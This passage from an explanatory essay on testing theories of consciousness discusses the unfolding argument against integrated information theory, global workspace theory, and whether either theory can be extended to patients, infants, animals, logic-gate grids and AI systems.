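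In a third version of GNWT, consciousness is the availability of information for report and other uses. Hoel quotes Daniel Dennett, who warned theorists against treating global accessibility as a cause of consciousness, since "it *is* consciousness". Kleiner and Hoel think the second result arguably applies here, because the subject can already report whatever is conscious according to the theory.

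However, people don't always report what they are able to report. Ben might have a face in his workspace but press the wrong button or say nothing. An experimenter who inferred his experience only from the button could then find a mismatch with the theory's prediction. The theory becomes untestable only if the experimenter treats every sign that information is available as a sign of experience and accepts no other evidence. Most researchers who study access consciousness do roughly this, which makes sense if they only want to explain access. They can still test whether the brain achieves access through ignition, and the missing response when a picture disappeared was evidence against one account of how it does so.

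### Counting reports only from brains like ours

Defenders of IIT can drop the rule that a report always means the same thing. Usher and colleagues recommend testing theories on people and leaving out systems that differ greatly from us. They would also count neural data and first-person experience as evidence alongside behaviour, which goes against the fourth premise of the unfolding argument.

Kleiner and Hoel object that this would make the behaviour of other species worthless as evidence, although researchers study consciousness in animals as distant from us as octopuses. But the similarities that justify Anna's trust in Ben's reports are weaker in a monkey and weaker again in an octopus, so the behaviour of these animals could count as weaker evidence rather than none.

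An engineered twin also deserves suspicion. If an engineer builds a network to match Ben's answers, the network will output "face" whether or not it experiences anything, so its answers are no more evidence of experience than an actor's scripted groans are evidence of pain.

This reason is weaker for a twin made by unfolding. Each neuron in the twin does what one neuron in the original did at one time step. A functionalist can say that the twin's reports come from the same process as the original's, laid out in space instead of repeated over time. IIT's defenders will answer that it isn't the same process without feedback. Whether the twin is enough like us therefore depends on whether feedback matters to consciousness, which is what the test was supposed to settle.

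Restricting the tests to people may not remove the problem. Kleiner and Hoel suspect that researchers could change the relevant internal data in a human brain without changing the report. According to IIT, for example, disabling silent neurons could change a person's experience without changing any of the activity that produces the report. If the mice in the planned experiment on silent neurons behave normally, IIT's defenders cannot attribute the result to the strangeness of artificial systems.

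### Systems that nobody has tested

It may also seem odd to call a theory false because of a system that doesn't exist. A falsification normally requires an observation, and nobody has observed a feedforward human brain. Building one would be infeasible, and it would match a person only for a limited time.

Doerig and colleagues reply that the existence of such networks is a mathematical fact. They also point to real networks, with and without feedback, that do the same complex task, such as playing Atari games better than people. Kleiner and Hoel's proof likewise needs only systems that an experimenter could have tested in principle.

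The reply weakens the charge that IIT is already false, because nobody has found a subject whose trustworthy report contradicts it. It doesn't answer the charge that part of IIT is untestable. Everyone already agrees on what the twin would say, so IIT's proponents could build one, hear its reports, and still assert that it has no experience.

### Letting a theory overrule a report

IIT's proponents could answer that a claim can be well supported even if nobody can check it directly. Physicists trust their theories about the inside of a black hole, though no one could send back a measurement from there. If tests in people supported IIT strongly enough, perhaps scientists could trust it over reports elsewhere. SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) describes a reply of this kind from defenders of IIT, who consider it fair to use what scientists know about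 a person's internal structure when comparing that person with a black box.

Everyone already rejects some reports of consciousness. We dismiss the "Yes" that Gamez's 13-line program gives when asked if it is conscious, because we know how it produces the answer.

Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, respond that science needs measurements, and that experience can be measured only through reports, brain activity and the relation between them. They add that IIT undermines itself, because if experience has no reliable connection with what people say about it, the reports behind IIT's axioms cannot be trusted either. The feedforward twin of an IIT researcher would also report having checked the five axioms by introspection.

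A defender of IIT can accept this about the twin without accepting it about people. According to IIT, a person's experience is identical to a structure of causes in the brain, and that structure helps to produce what the person says. The twin's words have a different cause. But the researcher and the twin would make this argument in the same words, so only someone who is conscious could know that it was sound in their own case.

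Even if that is acceptable, a theory's success in people may not justify overruling the twin. Suppose IIT passed every test on human subjects. That would fit the hypothesis that experience is a structure of causes and effects, but it would fit equally well the hypothesis that experience depends on what a brain does, and that human brains do it with a lot of feedback. The two hypotheses differ only about systems like the twin, so the human results cannot show which is right.

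People came to trust thermometers over their own sensations partly because those sensations contradicted one another. That reason is missing in the twin's case, because the twin's reports conflict only with the theory, not with one another or with any independent instrument.

### Choosing the simpler theory

In other sciences, too, different theories sometimes fit all the same observations. Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the ether, an undetectable medium that was supposed to carry light, predicted the same result for every measurement as Einstein's special relativity. Physicists kept relativity because the ether added nothing to the predictions. Perhaps we can also use simplicity to decide whether the twin is conscious.

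Kleiner and Hoel argue that consciousness is a special case because brain scans and reports both come from the subject's physical state, and no instrument responds to the experience separately. By contrast, physicists testing a theory of how temperature depends on the motion of molecules measure the temperature with a thermometer and the motion by another method.

The contrast between thermometers and reports is less sharp than it looks, because if temperature is a matter of how molecules move, a thermometer's reading also depends only on physical states. The difference is that everyone agrees that thermometers respond to temperature, while there is no comparable agreement about what a twin's reports respond to. The comparison therefore leads back to the dispute over whose reports count.

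Both sides of that dispute can claim simplicity, so it doesn't resolve the matter. A functionalist can say that a difference in experience that makes no difference to behaviour is as unnecessary as the ether was in physics. A proponent of IIT can say that identifying experience with causal structure is simpler, because it applies to every system in the same way and nobody has to decide what counts as an input, an output or a report.

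IIT's proponents might appeal instead to how well their theory fits the general character of experience. Kleiner and Hoel answer that this fit could replace testing only if the theory followed uniquely from experience. They do not think it does, since the same axioms seem compatible with different physical requirements. Negro's criticism of IIT's explanation of unity supports their view.

### Looking for a way between the two results

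Kleiner and Hoel see two possible solutions. One is a theory in which experience itself affects physical events, so that a system without it would eventually behave differently. Accepting such a theory means giving up the assumption that physical causes account for everything that happens in the brain. The other is what they call lenient dependency, in which reports constrain a theory's predictions without fixing them completely. They knew of no current theory or experiment that met this condition.

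Hanson and Walker suggest that a theory should give the same result for any two systems that researchers cannot distinguish by the evidence they use to infer experience. Their example is group complexity, which removes all the feedback from a system and then measures how complicated its computation is. It gives both tollbooths the same score. It could also fail a test, for instance if it rose when people fell into dreamless sleep. Hanson and Walker admit that a single number seems much too simple to describe what experience is like.

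Hoel's paper, first posted in December 2025, applies the dilemma to language models. A model that no longer changes after training gives the same outputs as some very wide feedforward network and some lookup table. Hoel argues that only an untestable theory could count the table as conscious, and that a theory that counted only the model as conscious would fail when the table replaced the model, because the outputs would stay the same. He concludes that such models are not conscious and proposes that consciousness requires continual learning, which a fixed table cannot reproduce. The proof assumes that a testable theory of consciousness exists and that experimenters infer experience from outputs alone. Hoel acknowledges that someone could trust only human reports, but points out that a model's words would then be no evidence that it was conscious. His proposal about learning is also open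 to question, because a table that listed a response to every possible history of inputs would behave like a learner. Hoel excludes this table because it takes a different kind of input, but a critic could reject that reason.

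## From people who can report to patients, animals and machines

A theory can pass every test on people who can report their experiences and still leave open whether a newborn or a computer is conscious. To apply the theory to either, researchers have to assume that whatever accompanies experience in those people also accompanies it elsewhere. Passing the tests does not justify this extrapolation.

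In an invented example, a robot that cannot report anything is conscious according to theory A but not according to theory B. The theories agree about people, and each gives a probability of 0.8 to the result of every experiment on human subjects. Anna starts with a credence of 0.2 in each theory and 0.6 in both being false. If both are false, each result has a probability of 0.5.

After ten experiments, the probability of the whole series of results is about 0.107 under either theory (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times) and about 0.001 if both are false. Anna's credence in each theory rises from 0.20 to 0.49, so she is nearly certain that one of them is true. But the odds between them are still one to one, and she has no idea whether the robot is conscious. Ben differs from Anna only in his starting credences, which were 0.3 in A and 0.1 in B. He ends with 0.74 and 0.25, still three to one,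 and thinks the robot is probably conscious.

An experiment would help if the theories predicted different results. If the result had a probability of 0.8 under A and 0.4 under B, the odds would double in favour of A. IIT and GNWT make different predictions about people, so joint experiments can change the odds between them. Two versions of the same theory are harder to separate, such as the claim that human experience requires feedback and the claim that all experience does. Usher and colleagues propose to test the claim about people by using magnetic pulses to interfere with feedback in the brain. They accept that nobody could run this test on a robot that has no feedback to interfere with. They would therefore limit the conclusion to human consciousness, and say that a general theory would need a further argument.

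### The circle of tests and theories

Testing a robot for consciousness directly would avoid the need to choose a theory first. In 2024 the philosopher Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and others discussed such tests, which they call C-tests. According to the summary in *All animals are conscious in their own way*, they classify a test partly by the group it applies to, its sensitivity (the share of conscious subjects it detects) and its specificity (the share of unconscious subjects it correctly rules out). They also ask how confident we can be in those two figures.

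To measure either figure, researchers need subjects whose state they already know. They can ask healthy adults, but for a fish they would have to rely on a theory, and no theory has been tested on fish. Chopra (2026), in *AI Consciousness Requires Validated Models of Human Consciousness*, summarizes the circular problem that Bayne and his colleagues identified, in which researchers need tests to validate theories and theories to validate tests.

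The debate about whether fish feel pain is an example. *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* points out that fish cannot feel pain if consciousness requires loops between the thalamus and the cortex, because they have no cortex. If local feedback is enough, they might. Knowing whether fish feel pain could help us choose between the theories, but at present we don't know that, or which theory we could use to work it out.

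A test that works on healthy adults can also fail in other people. Doctors increasingly use the P300 wave to supplement bedside examinations, but Tononi and Koch note that it is absent in many minimally conscious patients and in some people with brain damage who can communicate. A similar wave appears in infants aged six to 16 months, though it is weaker, later and more variable than in adults. A newborn without it might experience nothing, or might have experiences that do not produce the wave in an immature brain. Researchers later found that the P3b disappears in adults who don't have to report, which makes its absence in a newborn even less informative.

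Some researchers try to break the circle by assuming a theory and applying it to other species, which the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the theory-heavy approach. *Consciousness at sea* warns that this can settle the question before anyone collects evidence. A theory that requires language or a mammalian cortex excludes most animals by definition, and IIT may include some by definition. Other researchers look for features that seem to indicate consciousness, without committing to a theory. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose unlimited associative learning, an open-ended ability to learn new associations. The objection is that without a theory, there is little reason to think such a feature reliably indicates consciousness.

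### Moving outward by small steps

Early users of thermometers faced a similar circle, and got out of it by starting with cases where their sensations were trustworthy. Tononi and Koch propose something similar for IIT:

1. Each of us tests the theory on our own experience, for example by asking whether phi collapses in dreamless sleep and returns in dreams.
2. Researchers extend the theory to other healthy people.
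3. They extend it to slightly harder cases, such as monkeys that have learned to give reports like ours.
4. If the theory has done well, they apply it to patients with small islands of working brain tissue, newborns, very different animals and machines.

Researchers can check some of these steps afterwards. A sleeper can't report a dream while it is happening, but researchers can wake the person and ask. Tononi and Boly say that weak slow waves at the back of the brain go with dreaming so reliably that researchers can be confident someone is dreaming without waking them. Careful questions straight after a seizure or an anaesthetic can provide similar evidence, although a patient who remembers nothing may have been unconscious or may have forgotten the experience.

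Bayne and his colleagues also suggest using variants of tests that people already accept. In Owen's scanner test, for example, asking a patient to imagine playing tennis is much like asking her to raise a hand, except that the scanner detects the response. Passing is convincing evidence of consciousness under almost any theory, but Tononi and Boly point out that some brain-damaged patients who are plainly conscious fail such demanding tasks.

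Beyond the monkeys, nobody can ask the subject afterwards what it experienced, and the uncertainty builds up with each step. If each step had a 90 percent chance of being sound and the chances were independent, a chain of seven steps would have less than a 50 percent chance of being sound. It is also unclear which steps are small, because ordering the cases by their distance from us requires assuming what consciousness depends on. A computer that reproduces all our abilities is close to us if consciousness depends on what a system does, but further from us than a mouse is if consciousness depends on physical causes and effects.

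### Looking for markers that occur together

Another approach is to look for many markers at once, as Mckilliam does with mental imagery, so that no single marker has to be decisive. If several abilities go with reported experience in people, and an animal has most of them, experience may be the best explanation. The evidence for mammals is good by this standard. Tononi and Koch report that trained macaques press buttons to indicate what they see much as human volunteers do, and even signal when they see nothing. Studies of primates, rodents and other groups have also found long-range planning, empathy and signs that the animals know their own mental states.

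However, people can also do complicated things with little or no awareness, such as simple arithmetic, adjusting their grip to an object or typing quickly. Tononi and Koch ask whether a bee finding its way through a maze is more like a person deliberating or a person typing. Several markers might also occur together because they all depend on flexible learning, even if that learning involves no experience. Researchers can guard against this by choosing abilities that people lose when they don't consciously see a stimulus, rather than ones that merely look clever. This strengthens the inference to consciousness in animals whose brains resemble ours. It helps less with machines trained to imitate people, which might show the whole cluster of markers just because of that training.

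### Letting predictive success set the limits

Chopra proposes that a theory should earn "extrapolation rights" through its success in people. There would be no pass mark, but confidence in the theory would rise with each confirmed prediction, and rise more if the prediction was surprising. Predicting that an anaesthetic removes consciousness would add little confidence, because almost every theory implies it. Confidence would rise much more if, in Chopra's imagined example, a theory correctly predicted that stimulating a particular brain region at a particular frequency would make people see red where there is green.

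Chopra concludes that confident claims about conscious AI are premature, since neither IIT nor GNWT has such a record. This follows from almost any view of evidence. But the invented robot example shows that such a record is not enough, because two theories can both have one and still lead to opposite answers. A theory's success must also be one that its rivals would not have shared, and those rivals must include a version of the same theory that applies only to people.

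Chopra compares the method to finding water on a distant planet. Scientists learn on Earth which pattern of light indicates water, then look for that pattern in the planet's light. They have good reason to expect water to absorb light in the same way everywhere. Researchers have no such assurance about consciousness, because nobody knows whether the brain activity that goes with experience in people is essential to it or only the human way of producing it.

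Chopra would also test an extrapolated theory by looking for unexpected behaviour that it predicts in conscious machines. That could work for a theory that equates consciousness with certain abilities, but not for IIT, because under IIT two machines could behave identically even though only one was conscious.

### Scott Aaronson's unconscious circuit

IIT's implications for very simple systems show how much depends on extrapolation. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson posed what he called the "Pretty-Hard Problem", which is to find a rule that tells us which physical systems are conscious and agrees with common sense wherever common sense gives a clear answer. He argues in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* that IIT fails because it implies enormous amounts of consciousness in circuits that do nothing interesting.

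His main example is a system that stores a list of numbers, treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial and replaces them with the polynomial's values at different points. If the list is 3 and 5, the polynomial is 3 + 5*x*, and its values at *x* = 1 and *x* = 2 are 8 and 13. Each new number depends on both old ones. In a longer list, each new number depends on all the old ones, so however one divides the system in two, each part has a large effect on the other.

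Aaronson calculated phi for a slightly altered version of this system with *n* numbers, each with *p* possible values. He found that

phi = (*n*/2) × log₂ *p*,

which is half of all the information the system can hold. With about 10¹⁴ numbers, phi would be higher than any plausible estimate for a human brain. CD and DVD players use this kind of calculation to correct errors, and Aaronson thinks it absurd that starting one should create a mind.

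Aaronson considered the reply that real logic gates connect to only a few others, which might lower phi. But engineers can wire sparse networks in which every large group of gates still influences many others. He also considered the reply that the calculation runs in one direction and stops, whereas IIT requires feedback. He answers that one could feed the result back in and repeat the calculation indefinitely.

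Tononi did not dispute the main conclusion. According to Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Tononi noted that the calculation used an outdated version of phi, then went further and said that even a flat square grid of simple logic gates would be conscious. Aaronson had in mind XOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs differ.

Under IIT, a large square grid of gates has a higher phi than a row of the same number of gates because cutting the grid in half severs more links. A cut through the middle of a square of a million gates, with 1,000 on each side, severs about 1,000 links, compared with one link in a row of a million gates. Phi for a square grid therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of gates, while phi for a row stays tiny however long the row is. A big enough grid would have a higher phi than any human brain.

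### Intuition against theory

Aaronson argues that we learn what "consciousness" means from clear cases. We are conscious when awake, other people appear to be too, and rocks and walls are not. A theory can surprise us about fish or fetuses, but if it gets the clear cases wrong, it is a theory of something else. He compares IIT to a new thermometer that shows boiling water to be colder than ice. We would discard such a thermometer rather than conclude that physicists had been wrong about heat.

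Tononi replied that people once thought it was common sense that the Sun went round the Earth. He argued that we should judge a theory of consciousness by facts such as the effects of sleep and brain damage, and then trust it about systems for which we otherwise have only intuition.

Each is right that the other's position has a drawback. If Anna is 99 percent sure that a grid experiences nothing, and IIT implies that it is conscious, her credence in IIT cannot consistently be higher than 1 percent. If her credence in IIT is 50 percent, she must think it at least 50 percent likely that the grid is conscious. Probability theory rules out holding both credences, but which one she should change depends on how good her reasons for each are.

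The intuition that the grid has no experience is weaker than it feels. Anyone can feel that ice is colder than boiling water, but nobody has ever observed that a wall lacks experience. A reader of Aaronson's blog asked him to imagine that people could feel heat only in an electric kettle. They would notice that the kettle was hot only when it was plugged in, and would conclude that a frying pan, which has no plug, could never be hot. Aaronson agreed with the point, but said that his clear cases concern observable signs of consciousness, such as intelligence. It is easy to establish that the grid lacks intelligence, but a person can have a vivid dream without doing anything intelligent, so it doesn't follow that the grid has no experience.

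Tononi's case for trusting the theory is weaker still. Aaronson noticed that Tononi counts the cerebellum's low phi as a success for IIT, since the cerebellum is not conscious. But Tononi can't be sure of that, because the cerebellum might have experiences it can't report. If we can't rely on common sense about whether the grid is conscious, we can't rely on it about the cerebellum either.

Another reader defended Tononi on this point. People who lose their cerebellum report no loss of experience, which is evidence that it does not contribute to the consciousness people report. IIT is supposed to identify which parts of the brain belong to that consciousness, so the cerebellum is a fair test that requires no intuition about isolated systems. The defence succeeds, but the cerebellum result supports only IIT's account of which parts of a reporting brain matter. It gives no evidence about a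 grid that isn't part of anyone's brain.

Tononi also tried to make the conscious grid seem less strange. Someone staring at a blank wall experiences a space full of locations, distances and directions, and he argued that only something like a grid could account for this. Aaronson answered that seeing a wall feels like something, but this doesn't mean that being a wall does. Looking at a rope is also a structured experience, with every point to the left or right of every other, yet IIT implies that a row of gates has almost no consciousness.

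Tononi and Boly now rely more on evidence from the brain. Much of the posterior cortex consists of grids, and damage to them removes the experience of matching parts of space. This is a better argument because it concerns the substrate of the experience rather than the wall a person is looking at. But those grids are parts of a working brain, so the effects of damage don't show that a grid would be conscious on its own.

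Aaronson's circuits therefore don't refute IIT as a failed experiment would, since nobody can find out what they experience. But they give anyone who shares his intuition a good reason to doubt that IIT holds outside the brain. Tononi could reasonably ask such a person to give up the intuition if IIT had a long record of surprising successes that its rivals couldn't match. IIT has few such successes so far, and all of them come from studies of brains.

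### What each theory implies

IIT's proponents have worked out its implications for other systems in some detail. GNWT's implications depend on whether one extrapolates its core claim or its proposed neural implementation. The core claim requires only that a system make information available to many processes at once, which a computer or an octopus might do. The implementation relies on long-range neurons, and would restrict consciousness to animals with brains fairly like ours. Experiments have mostly tested the implementation, but Dehaene relies on the core claim when he says that machines could in principle be conscious.

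The table applies GNWT's core, together with what Tononi and his co-authors infer from IIT.

| System | IIT | GNWT |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with isolated patches of working cortex | Perhaps a limited experience, if a patch has a high enough phi | Unconscious, unless the patches can still broadcast to many processes |
| Bee | Conscious if its brain contains a large main complex | Conscious if its brain broadcasts information widely |
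| Lab-grown tissue organised like the posterior cortex | Possibly highly conscious, even without senses or abilities | Unconscious unless it contains a workspace |
| Conventional computer that does everything people do | Unconscious | Conscious if its program includes a workspace |
| Very large grid of logic gates | Conscious | Unconscious |

#### Patients and infants

The theories could lead doctors to different conclusions about a patient whose prefrontal cortex is badly damaged but whose posterior cortex is largely intact. Tononi and Boly think patients who can barely follow a face with their eyes probably have rich sensory experiences, partly because their perturbational complexity index is nearly always as high as that of people who are clearly conscious. A supporter of GNWT would ask whether the remaining network can still broadcast information, because if it can't, the patient's brain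 might register a painful injury without the patient feeling pain.

The index does not settle this, because a high value also fits a brain that can still broadcast. Until the question is settled, the cautious course is to treat such a patient as able to suffer, because an unnecessary painkiller usually does much less harm than untreated pain.

Tononi and Boly offer only guidelines on consciousness in infants. In young rodents, patches of cortex are active before they are connected, so no large complex can exist. Connections then grow rapidly but fairly randomly, which keeps phi low because the neurons do not yet respond in different enough ways. When the wiring settles into a grid, phi could rise suddenly, and the experience of space with it. If human brains develop similarly, IIT's best estimate of when rich experience begins would be when this happens. Under GNWT, the relevant time would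 instead be when the long-range connections between areas can sustain a broadcast, which could be a different time.

#### Animals

Both theories make consciousness likely in other mammals, whose brains have much the same cells and layout as ours. They give less guidance about a bee, which has about 800,000 neurons packed up to ten times as densely as those in our cortex. Tononi and Boly would want a complete map of its wiring, because the bee's brain might be organised like our cortex or like our cerebellum. If the estimated phi of its main complex were a tenth of a dreaming person's, but still far higher than that of a person in dreamless sleep, they would conclude that the bee has experiences.

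The invented example illustrates the risk of this kind of inference. We could calculate the bee's phi from the map, but a supporter of GNWT could accept the number and still deny that the bee was conscious. An experiment on how bees use information might show whether they have something like a workspace, but a supporter of IIT could dismiss that result too. If both theories gave the same answer, Anna could be more confident, but she shouldn't treat them as independent evidence, because both drew on the same few facts about people.

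#### Machines

The disagreement is sharpest about computers. Tononi and Boly cite a proof that a simple conventional computer can reproduce the behaviour of a small system of logic gates without sharing its cause-effect structure. The computer breaks up into many small modules with tiny amounts of phi, and these stay much the same whatever program it runs. The result holds for conventional computers of any size, so by their theory even a perfect simulation of a human brain would not have that brain's experience. Tononi and Koch compare this to simulating a star, which does not bend space around the computer.

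Tononi and Koch accept that, under IIT, hardware whose physical parts were wired like a brain could approach our level of consciousness. The same brain model could therefore have rich experience on one machine and none on another, while giving the same answers on both. According to GNWT's core claim, the machine makes no difference to consciousness as long as the program contains a working broadcast.

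In *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, published in *Nature* in October, Seth, Block and Tononi (2026) argue that intelligence differs from consciousness, that there are good reasons to doubt that consciousness is a matter of computation, and that on some theories it depends on what a system is made of. They conclude that silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious and that researchers should assume it is not. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, objects that they define intelligence as performing any function, so any ability a machine displays counts as more intelligence and no experiment on its abilities could be evidence of consciousness. Fleming points out that research on people has linked consciousness to particular functions, such as global availability and the ability to monitor one's own mind, and that researchers can look for these in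 machines. This is a good objection to the first argument, but it doesn't affect the other two. Finding such functions in a machine would still not settle whether it is conscious, because we can't tell from research on people whether the functions make up consciousness or only accompany it in a human brain.
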